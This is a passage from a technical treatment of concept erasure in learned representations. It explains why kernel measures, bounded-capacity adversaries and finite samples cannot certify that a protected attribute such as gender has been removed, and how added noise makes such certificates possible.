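A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel is not, as the integer sets show. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, explain why by breaking the difference between two distributions into frequencies. For a bounded continuous kernel that depends only on x − y, the squared MMD is a weighted sum of the squared differences at each frequency, and the kernel is characteristic exactly when every range of frequencies has positive weight.

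For the Gaussian kernel, the weight at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−s²ω²/2), which is never zero but shrinks quickly as ω grows. With s = 0.1, a wave that oscillates ten times between 0 and 1 has less than three billionths of the weight of frequency zero. An MMD of exactly zero therefore rules out every adversary, but if the MMD is only small, there may still be a large difference at high frequencies.

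Suppose R lies between 0 and 1, with density 1 when A = 0 and density 1 + sin(2πkx) when A = 1, and the two groups are equally common. The second density has k peaks. For every k, the total variation distance is half the average of |sin|, which is 1/π, or about 0.32, so an adversary who guesses A = 1 wherever the sine is positive is right about 66% of the time. With s = 0.1, however, the MMD falls from 0.32 for k = 1 to 0.023 for k = 10 and 0.0023 for k = 100, and it keeps shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/k.

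Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove this in general. Under mild conditions on the kernel, they construct, for any ε > 0, distributions that differ non-trivially but have an MMD below ε. A narrower kernel gives more weight to high frequencies, but at any fixed width, a large enough k still brings the MMD below ε. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the covariance between the kernel features of R and those of A. If the feature of A is simply its value, 0 or 1, HSIC equals [p(1 − p)]² MMD², so it has the same weakness.

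*Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf, 2016) states that, for a continuous characteristic kernel, MMD shrinks to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly, meaning that the averages of each fixed bounded continuous function approach each other. In the example, an adversary who fixes one continuous score in advance gains less and less from it as k grows, but an adversary who sees the erased data can choose a different score for each k.

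A small MMD also limits adversaries with smooth scores, because the averages of any function g in the kernel's space differ by at most ‖g‖ × MMD. For k = 100, the averages of sin(2πkx) differ by ½, so its norm must be at least 222. An erasure guarantee based on MMD therefore needs a bound on the norms of future adversaries.

A small network can compute a function with a large norm. The function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, needs only two ReLUs, common neural network units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each further application of the function to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so eleven layers, with 22 units in all, produce 1,024 peaks. With its input shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, this network carries out the 66% attack for k = 1,024, where the MMD is about 0.0002. The right weights may be difficult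 to find by ordinary training, even though the network is small.

### Why linear erasure in a kernel space is not enough

Applying a linear eraser to the characteristic features φ(X) does not guarantee erasure, even though equal averages of those features imply independence. The eraser produces a new vector, and an adversary can apply nonlinear functions to that vector too.

The earlier example had two normal groups with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3. Suppose the features are now (X, X²). Only the second feature has different means in the two groups, 1 and 9, and it is uncorrelated with the first. LEACE therefore replaces X² with its overall mean of 5 and returns (X, 5). No linear predictor can use this vector, but an adversary can square the first coordinate to recover X² and regain the original accuracy of 74%.

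Erasing in this way with a Gaussian kernel removes no information if the two groups have different densities. LEACE subtracts from each φ(x) a multiple of one fixed vector, the difference between the group means. Two different inputs x and y could have the same erased features only if φ(x) − φ(y) were a multiple of that difference. This cannot happen with a Gaussian kernel, because its features distinguish a difference between two single points from any multiple of a difference between two densities. Each input therefore keeps a distinct feature vector, so an adversary with unlimited computing power could reconstruct X, and the mutual information with A is unchanged.

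*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* raises the same objection to earlier kernel methods and adds that those methods would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed.

Another difficulty is that the later layers of a language model expect a vector of the original kind, so the edited features have to be turned back into one. This is the pre-image problem, and it usually has no exact solution. In the example, an ordinary number r would need r = X and r² = 5 at once, which is possible only if X is √5 or −√5. The best compromise minimises (r − X)² + (r² − 5)². If X = 0, there are two equally good answers, r = 2.12 and r = −2.12. For other values, setting the derivative to zero gives

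X = 2r³ − 9r

The compromise squeezes the data into two narrow clusters. For X = 3 the best r is 2.27, and for X = 6 it is 2.40. The groups now look much more alike, but an adversary can still use the formula to recover X exactly and guess as accurately as before. The mean squares of r also differ slightly between the groups, so the guarantee against predictors that use r² no longer holds.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, approximate the kernel features with 1,024 numbers and find a projection of these features that defeats linear adversaries. They then train a neural network to map each original vector to a new vector whose features should resemble the projected ones and contain little of the removed direction. This offers no exact guarantee even for the chosen kernel. A different kernel, or the same kernel with another width, uses different features,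 and in their experiments the protection did not carry over.

Independence requires applying the kernel after the erasure, so that the averages of φ(r(X)) match, rather than those of an edited φ(X). *Obliviator* uses this condition, but it has no closed-form solution because r is inside the nonlinear map φ. The method also assumes that any dependence between R and A is smooth. Without such an assumption, a sufficiently complicated function could show apparent dependence in a finite sample of independent data. The assumption excludes dependence such as the wave with many peaks.

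### Information that is present but unusable

An adversary's computing power matters as much as the shape of its functions. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced V-information to express this. V-information measures the information that an adversary limited to a set of functions V can use. The paper's main example is a message encrypted with the RSA cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can easily decrypt it. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the text, so the ciphertext has the same mutual information with any label as the text does. But if V contains only ordinary language-processing functions, the V-information in the ciphertext is close to zero.

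Suppose part of a representation R is an encryption of A, randomized so that an adversary cannot identify A by encrypting both possible values and comparing the results. Each ciphertext decrypts to only one value, so R determines A. The mutual information between R and A is therefore at its maximum, H(A), and the total variation distance between the groups is 1. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient adversary without the key can predict A noticeably better than by guessing.

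This also limits what an auditor can establish. Suppose that in one dataset of pairs (R, A), R is an encryption of A, and in another, R is an encryption of an unrelated coin flip. Erasure has failed completely in the first dataset and succeeded perfectly in the second. If the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, so no efficient test can tell the datasets apart, even with a very large number of examples. An efficient test that could certify independence for every distribution would therefore break the cipher. The argument relies on standard but unproved assumptions in cryptography. It concerns the worst case and is not evidence that BERT encodes gender in this way.

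Someone who knows how the data was generated may have an easier task, because they can delete the ciphertext without being able to read it. Belrose and colleagues make an exception to their conjecture for data generated by a known algorithm, where one can remove the dependence by cutting the causal links between A and X. The difficulty returns if nobody knows which parts of the vector depend on A, or if the same ciphertext also contains something useful.

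Processing R can increase V-information, as decryption does, but cannot increase mutual information. An engineer who drives V-information to zero at one layer therefore has no guarantee for the next layer, unless V includes everything an adversary could compute by processing R first. Even without a cipher, a highly nonlinear encoding may contain much information but little that is usable, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes.

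Adversarial training may reward such encodings. If an eraser has to defeat the predictors in V while preserving as much of X as possible, hiding A from V can score as well as removing it. Xu and colleagues tested whether features trained against one family of predictors resist another. Their three datasets covered income, credit and health, and the concept was gender, age or a combination of the two. One family predicted A from the labels of similar training examples, and the others were neural networks with two and three layers. Each family usually extracted the least information from features trained against it. In one case, features trained against the similarity-based predictors looked evenly mixed, but a two-layer network still reached an AUC of 0.857. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5.

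### Networks of bounded size

A limit on the size of the adversary's network leaves a similar gap. The relevant theory comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator learns to produce realistic data while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell its output from real data. The discriminator does the same job as an adversary who tries to tell two groups apart. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define the neural net distance between two distributions as

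max over D of |E₁ D(R) − E₀ D(R)|

where D ranges over networks with p parameters and outputs between 0 and 1. They prove that roughly p/ε² points, up to a logarithmic factor, can imitate any distribution to within a neural net distance of ε.

If each of a network's p parameters takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16p) possible networks. For m points drawn at random from the distribution, the chance that a given network's average over the points differs from its average over the distribution by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). Once m exceeds about 5.5p/ε², the sum of these chances over all the networks is below 1, so there must be some set of m points on which every network's average is within ε of its average over the distribution.

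If p is one million and ε is 0.02, about 14 billion points suffice. Suppose R follows a continuous distribution when A = 0 and is uniform on these points when A = 1, and the two groups are equally common. Then no network of this size can guess A with more than 51% accuracy. An adversary with a table of the points is right essentially every time, because a continuous distribution almost never produces a point in the table. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the discriminator more samples does not help, because its capacity limits it. The table is far larger than the network, so the example does not show whether a slightly larger network would succeed. But it does show that two groups need not have similar distributions just because no network with a million parameters can tell them apart.

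As with MMD, a distance of exactly zero implies much more than a small one. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that a neural distance can separate any two distributions if weighted sums of its discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. On a bounded region, even networks with a single hidden unit satisfy this condition. If every discriminator has exactly the same average under both distributions, so does every weighted sum of them. If the averages can differ by up to ε, the weights multiply those differences, and approximating a complicated function can require very large weights. A small distance implies more when the set of discriminators is larger, but the paper's guarantee that results on a sample carry over to the population requires the set to be small.

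### Do only realistic adversaries matter?

Attackers do not usually have tables of 14 billion points, and few datasets separate the groups by the parity of a binary expansion. One could therefore require protection only against realistic adversaries. This has large practical benefits. It makes the LEACE formula available and allows smaller edits than full independence would require. It also makes leakage easier to measure, because Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated reliably from samples when V is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

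Restricting the adversary to a class V of predictors is most convincing when the adversary is a known, frozen model. If a researcher erases a concept at one layer to see whether the later layers use it, those layers are the only adversary that matters, and their weights are fixed. Belrose and colleagues argue that if no predictor in V can recover the concept, the model cannot use it either, provided V is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors may not meet that condition, since the later layers are nonlinear. Further training weakens the argument because the weights can adapt. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

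The assumption is much riskier for data that leaves its owner's control. A hospital that has shared representations of chest X-rays cannot take them back. Protection against V is then enough only if everyone who ever obtains them is limited to functions in V. Someone could get around it with a larger network, better features, outside knowledge that works like a key, or any other processing outside V.

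Cryptographers also restrict their adversaries, but usually to all algorithms that run in polynomial time. An adversary that adds another efficient step is still in that class. The security of a cipher typically depends on the difficulty of a specific mathematical problem that experts have tried hard to solve. Even so, a sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA. An eraser that defeats a two-layer network usually doesn't rely on a comparable problem, and the network's failure doesn't show whether a larger one would also fail or would recover the concept easily.

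## Results on finite samples: data can reveal a leak but cannot certify its absence

The encryption argument applies only to auditors with limited computing power. Having only a finite sample of pairs (R, A) limits even auditors with unlimited computing power, and showing this requires no cryptographic assumptions. An auditor can use the sample to prove that an erased representation leaks, but would need to know something about the distribution in advance to prove that it doesn't.

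A leak exists if at least one predictor beats a constant guess, so one successful probe is enough to prove it. Certifying that there is no leak requires an upper bound on the accuracy of every possible predictor, including those that nobody has tried.

### What a successful probe proves

Suppose an engineer trains a probe and then tests it on m fresh examples that played no part in the training. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of such a test:

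P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

The bound holds for any distribution and any probe, however complicated. Suppose the two groups are equally common and the probe is right on 53% of 10,000 fresh examples. If its true accuracy were 51% or less, the probability of a score this high would be at most exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. The engineer can therefore be very confident that the true accuracy is above 51%, which means the total variation distance between the groups is more than 0.02.

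The engineer can also put an upper bound on the accuracy of many probes at once by adding up these probabilities, as in the earlier argument about networks of bounded size. If the engineer chooses a million probes before the test and measures them on 10,000 fresh examples, then with 99% confidence every measured accuracy is within 3.1 percentage points of that probe's true accuracy. If the best probe scores 52%, the engineer can certify at that confidence level that none of the million has a true accuracy above 55.1%.

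This certificate covers only the probes on the list, not all functions, because there are infinitely many of them. If every example in the sample has a different value of R, some function predicts A perfectly on the sample, even if R contains no information about A. The auditor therefore learns nothing from the highest accuracy that any function can achieve on the sample. A general test of independence, such as one based on HSIC, can provide evidence of a leak by rejecting independence, but failing to reject it is not evidence that R is safe.

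### Two worlds that produce the same data

A simple construction shows that no method can provide the missing upper bound. It divides the space of representations into k cells, with R equally likely to fall in any of them, and compares two possible worlds.

In the coin world, A is a fair coin flip, independent of R, so erasure has succeeded perfectly. The best adversary guesses A correctly 50% of the time.

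In the lookup world, all examples in a cell share a fixed label, 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip before anyone collects data. An adversary with a table of the labels is always right, so erasure has failed completely.

An auditor sees n examples. As long as they all fall in different cells, their labels are independent fair coin flips in both worlds, so the data have the same distribution. Only a repeated cell can help, because two examples in the same cell always have the same label in the lookup world but agree only half the time in the coin world. The expected number of pairs that share a cell is

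n(n − 1) / 2k

With k = 2¹⁰⁰ cells and a billion examples, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Repeats become likely only after about 10¹⁵ examples. Splitting the range of each of 100 coordinates of a BERT vector in two would produce 2¹⁰⁰ cells.

Suppose an auditor's procedure certifies R as safe in the coin world 95% of the time. Averaged over the possible labellings, it must also certify R as safe in the lookup world about 95% of the time, because the two probabilities differ by at most 4 × 10⁻¹³, the chance of a repeat. So for some labellings, the procedure wrongly certifies R as safe about 95% of the time or more.

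The same reasoning applies to upper bounds. Suppose a procedure reports an upper bound on every adversary's accuracy, and the bound is correct with 99% confidence for every distribution. In the lookup world, the only correct bound is 100%, so the procedure must report 100% at least 99% of the time. It must then do the same in the coin world, where the best possible accuracy is 50%.

The same argument works without equal cells or fair coins, for any joint distribution of R and A in which R is continuous. Let η(r) be the probability that A = 1 when R = r. Divide the space into cells so small that n examples are very unlikely to share one. For each cell, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and keep it fixed. Then let A = 1 exactly when u < η(R). Samples of n examples look just as they did before, but R now determines A. So any data an auditor collects from a continuous representation would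 be almost as likely under a distribution where an adversary could recover A every time.

### How badly can an estimate of leakage fail?

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi use the same two worlds to prove a limit on estimating L*, the error rate of the best possible predictor of A. When the groups are equally common, L* = (1 − TV)/2. For every sample size n and every method of estimating L*, some distribution makes the estimate wrong by nearly ¼ or more on average. The proof adds one step to the cell argument. L* is ½ in the coin world and 0 in the lookup world. Whatever estimate an auditor reports, its distances from ½ and 0 add up to at least ½, so if the two worlds are equally likely, the average error is at least ¼.

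This is as bad as it could be, because L* always lies between 0 and ½, so an auditor who ignores the data and always reports ¼ is never wrong by more than ¼. In the worst case, using the data does not improve on that guarantee.

The theorem uses a different distribution for each n, so it does not rule out that an auditor could succeed by collecting more data from one fixed distribution. Some methods produce estimates that converge to L* for every distribution, but Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no method can guarantee how fast its estimates converge. For every method of estimating L* and every sequence of positive numbers aₙ that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution for which the average error is at least aₙ at infinitely many sample sizes. The sequence 1/ln ln n, for example, is still above 0.1 when n has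 9,000 digits. In the distribution they construct, R is a positive integer. Some values of R determine A and others leave it a coin flip, so the distribution combines the two worlds.

These results concern estimates that could be wrong in either direction. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) explains why a guarantee in one direction may still be possible. For example, with enough data, a statistician may be able to say with 95% confidence that an unknown density has at least three peaks, but can never say that it has at most three, because there could be many more that are too small to affect the sample.

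Donoho's method considers every distribution compatible with the data at the chosen confidence level and finds the smallest number of peaks among them. This gives a lower bound on the true number of peaks, but no upper bound is possible because some compatible distributions have arbitrarily many. The number of peaks is semicontinuous, meaning that a tiny change to a distribution can greatly increase the number of peaks but cannot remove a clear one. Donoho doesn't discuss leakage, but total variation distance and mutual information, which measure it, are semicontinuous in the same way. The coin world has lookup worlds extremely close to it that differ only in fine detail, whereas a distribution with a clear leak has no leak-free distribution nearby.

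An auditor can do better if R takes only k different values and k is small, because the auditor can count how often each value occurs in each group. But even counting takes a lot of data. Suppose R takes 1,000 values, all equally likely in both groups, so the true total variation distance is 0. An auditor who draws 1,000 examples from each group and compares the observed frequencies will find a distance of about 0.52, because chance alone makes the counts differ. With 100,000 examples from each group, the measured distance is still about 0.06.

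*Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows how much a better method can improve on comparing frequencies. The L₁ distance is the sum of |p − q| over all k values, where p and q are the probabilities of a value in the two groups, and it equals twice the total variation distance. Comparing frequencies has a worst-case error of order √(k/n), so n must be much larger than k. The best possible method has a worst-case error of order √(k/(n ln n)), so n must still be much larger than k/ln k.

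|p − q| is hard to estimate near p = q because it has a kink there. When p equals q, random errors in the frequencies can only push the absolute difference up from 0, so the naive estimate is too high exactly where erasure has worked. The improved method uses the observed difference when p and q are clearly unequal. When they are close, it replaces |p − q| with a polynomial, because polynomials of the probabilities have unbiased estimates. This reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about ln k, which is only 69 for k = 2¹⁰⁰, so the auditor would still need on the order of 10²⁸ examples.

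### The ln N theorem limits the wrong side

One well-known result about measuring mutual information seems directly relevant here. Consider any procedure that takes N examples of two variables and reports a lower bound on their mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that if N is at least 50, the reported bound is at most

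2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96, whatever the true value. (One nat is 1.44 bits.)

The proof also relies on repeats in the sample. The mutual information between two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Starting from a distribution with very many possible values, we keep the probabilities of the cN² most common ones, for some constant c, and spread the remaining probability evenly over cN² others. A sample of N examples is unlikely to contain any of the rare values twice before or after this change, so the pattern of repeats stays almost the same. But the new distribution has only 2cN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2cN²), or 2 ln N + ln 2c. A valid lower bound can rarely exceed this number for the new distribution, so it can rarely do so for the original.

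A related theorem in the same paper limits lower bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) when x comes from P. Mutual information is a special case of this divergence. Suppose an auditor knows P exactly and has N samples from Q. Now suppose the samples come instead from a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every event at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. Yet with probability at least ¼, none of the N samples comes from P, and the auditor sees data from Q alone. A lower bound that is correct for the mixture with probability 1 − δ must therefore be at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ when the data come from Q.

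These limits matter when two variables share hundreds of bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of successive video frames, whose mutual information grows with the number of objects in the scene. Proving that two variables share 100 nats would take at least e^47.5 examples, or about 4 × 10²⁰.

The limit has no effect on concept erasure. A binary concept contains at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and the 28 occupations in the biographies contain at most 3.3 nats, while the limit is 12.8 nats for 50 examples and 46 nats for a billion. The theorem therefore does not prevent an auditor from proving that R reveals everything about A, if it does. An auditor can also prove a smaller leak. If the groups are equally common and a probe has a true accuracy of 60%, R must contain at least 0.02 nats about A.

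An auditor needs an upper bound on the mutual information, and the cell argument applies directly to such bounds. A bound that is correct with 99% confidence for every distribution must be about 0.69 nats in the lookup world, and therefore also in the coin world, where the true value is 0.

### Could an attacker exploit a leak that the auditor cannot see?

The lookup world may seem harmless. If a billion examples tell an auditor nothing about the labels of new cells, they tell an attacker nothing either. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove a bound that makes this precise. For any method of training a predictor on n examples, the average error on a new example, taken over all labellings, is at least

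½ (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

The factor (1 − 1/k)ⁿ is the probability that the new example falls in a cell that the sample missed, where the predictor can only guess. With 2¹⁰⁰ cells and a billion examples, its accuracy exceeds 50% by less than one part in 10²¹. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe a more general version of this problem. For every learning rule and sample size, there is a distribution in which the labels are perfectly predictable but the rule's expected error stays above a fixed constant.

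So an attacker with the same data and no other advantage cannot exploit this leak, but an auditor has little reason to expect attackers to be so limited. Suppose there are a billion cells and the auditor has 10,000 examples. The expected number of repeats is 0.05, so the auditor can barely distinguish the two worlds. An attacker who later collects a billion labelled examples will have seen about 63% of the cells and can predict A with about 82% accuracy.

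An attacker who correctly guesses the form of the rule linking R to A may need very few examples to exploit it. Let R consist of 100 random bits, and let A be 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are ones. R has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so a lookup table would be useless. But an attacker who suspects a rule of this kind can treat each example as a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record which bits belong to the subset. About 110 examples are enough to solve for all 100 unknowns with 99.9% probability, and the attacker can then predict A perfectly. An auditor could run the same attack, but would have to think of it first. Since an attacker needs only one rule that works, the auditor would have to rule out every such rule to certify that there is no leak.

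An auditor can need less data than an attacker, because measuring how well the best predictor would do can take less data than building that predictor. Jiao, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Fundamental Limits is Easier than Achieving the Fundamental Limits*, prove that when R takes k values, estimating the best achievable error requires n to be much larger than k/ln k in the worst case, but training a classifier that comes close to this error requires n to be much larger than k. For some sample sizes, then, an auditor could detect a leak that an attacker with the same amount of data couldn't yet exploit. The two requirements differ by a factor of ln k, which is about 21 for a billion values, so this advantage disappears if the attacker has a few dozen times as much data or a good guess about the rule.

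### Assuming that the concept varies smoothly

In the lookup world, A changes unpredictably from one cell to the next, however small the cells are. An auditor who assumes that this doesn't happen can do better. Statisticians often make such assumptions. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves*, for example, cites Donoho's result as the reason to impose restrictions such as smoothness when estimating an unknown curve.

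Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, study a quantity that measures leakage well. Let v be the smallest mean squared error with which any function of R can predict A. If R and A are independent, the best prediction is the constant p = P(A = 1), and v = p(1 − p). Any dependence on a binary concept makes v smaller. For two equally common groups, v also bounds every adversary, since

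TV ≤ 2 √(¼ − v)

The estimator of v matches each example with a nearby one, so that every example serves as a neighbour exactly once, and takes half the average squared difference between the two labels. If η(r) hardly changes between neighbours, each pair is almost like two independent draws of A at the same r, and half their squared difference averages η(r)(1 − η(r)), the correct value. The method fails in the lookup world because neighbouring cells have unrelated labels, so the estimate comes out at ¼, the value for perfect erasure.

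Their theorem assumes that η is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that |η(r) − η(s)| is at most a fixed constant times the distance between r and s. The average error of the estimate is then of order n^(−1/2) in three or four dimensions and n^(−2/d) in d ≥ 5 dimensions. Halving this error bound takes 32 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ times as much in the 768 dimensions of a BERT vector.

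The auditor also cannot check the smoothness assumption from the data, because the cell argument turns any smooth η into one that jumps everywhere and produces the same samples. Ozair and colleagues use smoothness differently, proposing to replace mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which in its dual form compares distributions only through Lipschitz functions. This may be a good way to train representations, but as a measure of leakage it would limit only adversaries whose scores change gradually.

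### Adding noise so that smoothness is guaranteed

Gitiaux and Rangwala make the representation smooth instead of assuming that it is. After erasure, they add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, so that R = r(X) + noise. The noise makes certification possible partly because it blurs the fine detail that could hide a leak, which destroys the leaks that a sample would miss. In the earlier example, when the density has ten peaks, noise with σ = 0.1 reduces the best adversary's accuracy from 66% to 50.8%.

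Their theorems use a quantity called the χ² mutual information:

I_χ²(X; R) = E[p(R | X) / p(R)] − 1

It measures how much more likely a representation is given its own input than overall. For a deterministic eraser, it equals k − 1 if there are k possible outputs and is infinite if the output is continuous.

To state the results, let an auditor train a predictor f on n examples, and let Δ(f) be the difference between the groups in how often f outputs 1. The largest possible Δ is the total variation distance, so the auditor wants an f that comes close to it. For a deterministic eraser, Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that for every training method there is a distribution on which Δ(f) falls short of the total variation distance by at least

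(1 − 1/I_χ²)ⁿ

on average. If I_χ² is infinite, the shortfall is 1, which means that the auditor finds nothing although R determines A. LEACE and other deterministic erasers with continuous outputs are in this position.

In the other direction, a finite I_χ² is enough. Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of examples in the two groups, and let I₀ and I₁ be the χ² mutual information within each. Some auditor then has an average shortfall of at most 2(√(I₀/n₀) + √(I₁/n₁)). If M is the greatest length of any vector r(x), Gaussian noise keeps I₀ and I₁ below exp(M²/σ²), which gives

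average shortfall ≤ 2 exp(M²/2σ²) (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

The auditor that achieves this places a Gaussian of width σ at r(x) for every x in the sample, averages these Gaussians within each group to estimate the group's density, and guesses the group with the higher density. The auditor can then measure Δ for this rule on fresh data and add the shortfall to get an upper bound that covers every adversary, on average over training samples.

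The 1/√n rate is as good as one could hope for, and the dimension d does not appear explicitly in the bound. However, the exponential factor makes the required sample size grow very quickly with M/σ. For equal groups, bringing the bound down to 0.05 takes about 17,000 examples per group if M = σ, 52 million if M = 3σ, and 5 × 10¹⁴ if M = 5σ. The dimension also affects the bound indirectly, through M. A vector with 768 coordinates of size about 1 has a length of about 28, so noise of the same size as the coordinates gives M = 28σ and a useless bound.

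More noise lowers the factor but destroys information. By the standard formula for Gaussian channels, R can contain at most M²/(2σ²) nats about X. With M = 3σ this is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits, enough to distinguish about 90 inputs. Together, the two formulas imply that each additional bit R could carry quadruples the number of examples the bound requires.

This is a worst-case bound, and Gitiaux and Rangwala found that moderate noise worked better than the bound implies. They trained erasers on two spiral-shaped clouds of points, one for each group. Without noise, the neural networks used as auditors reached a Δ of only 0.04 to 0.05, but a new predictor trained afterwards reached about 0.8. For equally common groups, these values correspond to accuracies of about 52% and 90%. The new predictor reused layers from a network trained to reconstruct X from R, so it started with useful features that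 the auditors lacked. With noise, Δ was 0.08 for the auditor and 0.13 for the new predictor, but the reconstruction error was 1.19, compared with 0.09 or less for the methods without noise.

On images of simple shapes, noise reduced the difference between the auditor and the new predictor from at least 0.33 to 0.06 without increasing reconstruction error. In both experiments, the noisy certificate was still somewhat too optimistic. On income and health insurance claims records, with gender as the concept, enough noise made the certificate exceed what any of the trained networks achieved.

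The guarantee also assumes that an adversary sees only one noisy version of each representation. An adversary who obtains 100 versions of the same person's representation, each with fresh noise, can average them and reduce σ by a factor of 10. A certificate issued for M/σ = 1 would then have to cover M/σ = 10, for which the bound requires about 10⁴⁷ examples per group.

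## Dependence measures in thousands of dimensions: theory and simulations

Finite-sample limits apply to every auditing procedure. Many auditors and designers of erasers rely on kernel measures such as HSIC and MMD, which also have a weakness in high dimensions. When R has hundreds of coordinates, their values depend mostly on means and variances, even with a characteristic kernel.

### Estimating dependence from pairwise distances

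All of these measures compare examples two at a time. The simplest one for two groups is the energy distance:

ED = 2 E‖R₁ − R₀‖ − E‖R₁ − R₁′‖ − E‖R₀ − R₀′‖

The energy distance between two groups is twice the average distance between them, minus the average distance within each group. It is zero only if the groups have the same distribution. Replacing every distance with a negative kernel value turns it into the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²).

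Distance covariance extends the idea to any two variables. An auditor tabulates the distances between all pairs of examples, once in R and once in A. In each table, the auditor subtracts the row and column averages from each entry, then adds back the overall average. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and averaging the products gives the squared distance covariance. *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance* (Yao, Zhang and Shao, 2016) shows that a small change to the divisors makes this estimate unbiased. HSIC uses kernel values instead of distances. For a binary concept, the squared distance covariance equals 2[p(1 − p)]² ED, so it carries the same information as the energy distance.

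### Why a nonlinear measure becomes linear

Suppose the d coordinates of R are independent standard normal variables. When d = 1, the distance between two random examples averages 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.85, so some pairs are far closer than others. When d = 768, as in BERT, the average is 39.2 and the standard deviation is only 1.0. Almost all pairs are about equally far apart, because the squared distance adds up 768 independent terms whose fluctuations largely cancel.

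Let τ² be the average squared distance. When every distance is close to τ, the square root is almost a straight line over the relevant range:

‖R − R′‖ ≈ τ/2 + ‖R − R′‖² / 2τ

The squared distance equals ‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2R·R′. Subtracting the row and column averages removes the first two terms, since each depends on only one of the two examples. If R has mean zero, this leaves −R·R′/τ. If V is a second long vector with mean zero, its table reduces to −V·V′/τ_V in the same way, and the average product of the two is

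Σᵢⱼ Cov(Rᵢ, Vⱼ)² / (τ τ_V)

The measure has become a sum of squared covariances, which can be zero even when the variables are nonlinearly dependent. The same happens to HSIC, because a smooth kernel is also nearly linear over such a narrow range of distances.

*Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the sample versions of both measures. The theorems cover cases where the lengths of both vectors grow while the sample size n stays fixed or grows much more slowly. For example, if each coordinate depends on only a few neighbours, n² must be small compared with d. The coordinates also need finite variances and must not be too strongly correlated.

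The simulations measure power, which is how often a test detects a real dependence. Each test has a false alarm rate of about 5%. In the table, n is 60 and every coordinate of V is a function of the matching coordinate of R, so R determines V completely.

| Coordinates of V | d | Distance covariance | HSIC, Gaussian kernel | HSIC, Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squares of R's | 5 | 99% | 99.8% | 100% |
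| squares of R's | 30 | 35% | 36% | 78% |
| log of R's absolute values | 5 | 80% | 81% | 99.7% |
| log of R's absolute values | 30 | 12% | 12% | 22% |

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues compute the measure for each pair of single coordinates and add up the results. This detected the dependence every time in all four cases.

### What the measures detect for a binary concept

These theorems do not cover a binary concept, because A is a single number however long R is. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, study the case where one variable keeps its dimension and the other grows. Distance covariance then detects only whether the mean of each coordinate of R depends on A. For a binary concept, their formula simplifies to

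dCov²(R, A) ≈ (2/τ) ‖Cov(R, A)‖²

The right-hand side is zero exactly when R is linearly guarded. An auditor who applies distance covariance to LEACE's output may therefore get a value near zero only because LEACE has equalised the means.

The approximation assumes that all distances are close to a single value τ, which fails if one group is much more spread out than the other. Chakraborty and Zhang's theorem for two groups allows for such a difference in spread. In high dimensions, the main part of the energy distance vanishes exactly when the groups have equal means and equal total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates.

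Suppose all 768 coordinates are independent and normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The energy distance is about 18.5, which is easy to detect. Now suppose the standard deviation is 3 only in the first 384 coordinates for one group and only in the last 384 for the other, and 1 elsewhere. The groups then have equal total variance, and the energy distance falls to about 0.04. But an adversary can still identify the group almost every time by checking which half of the vector has the larger sum of squares.

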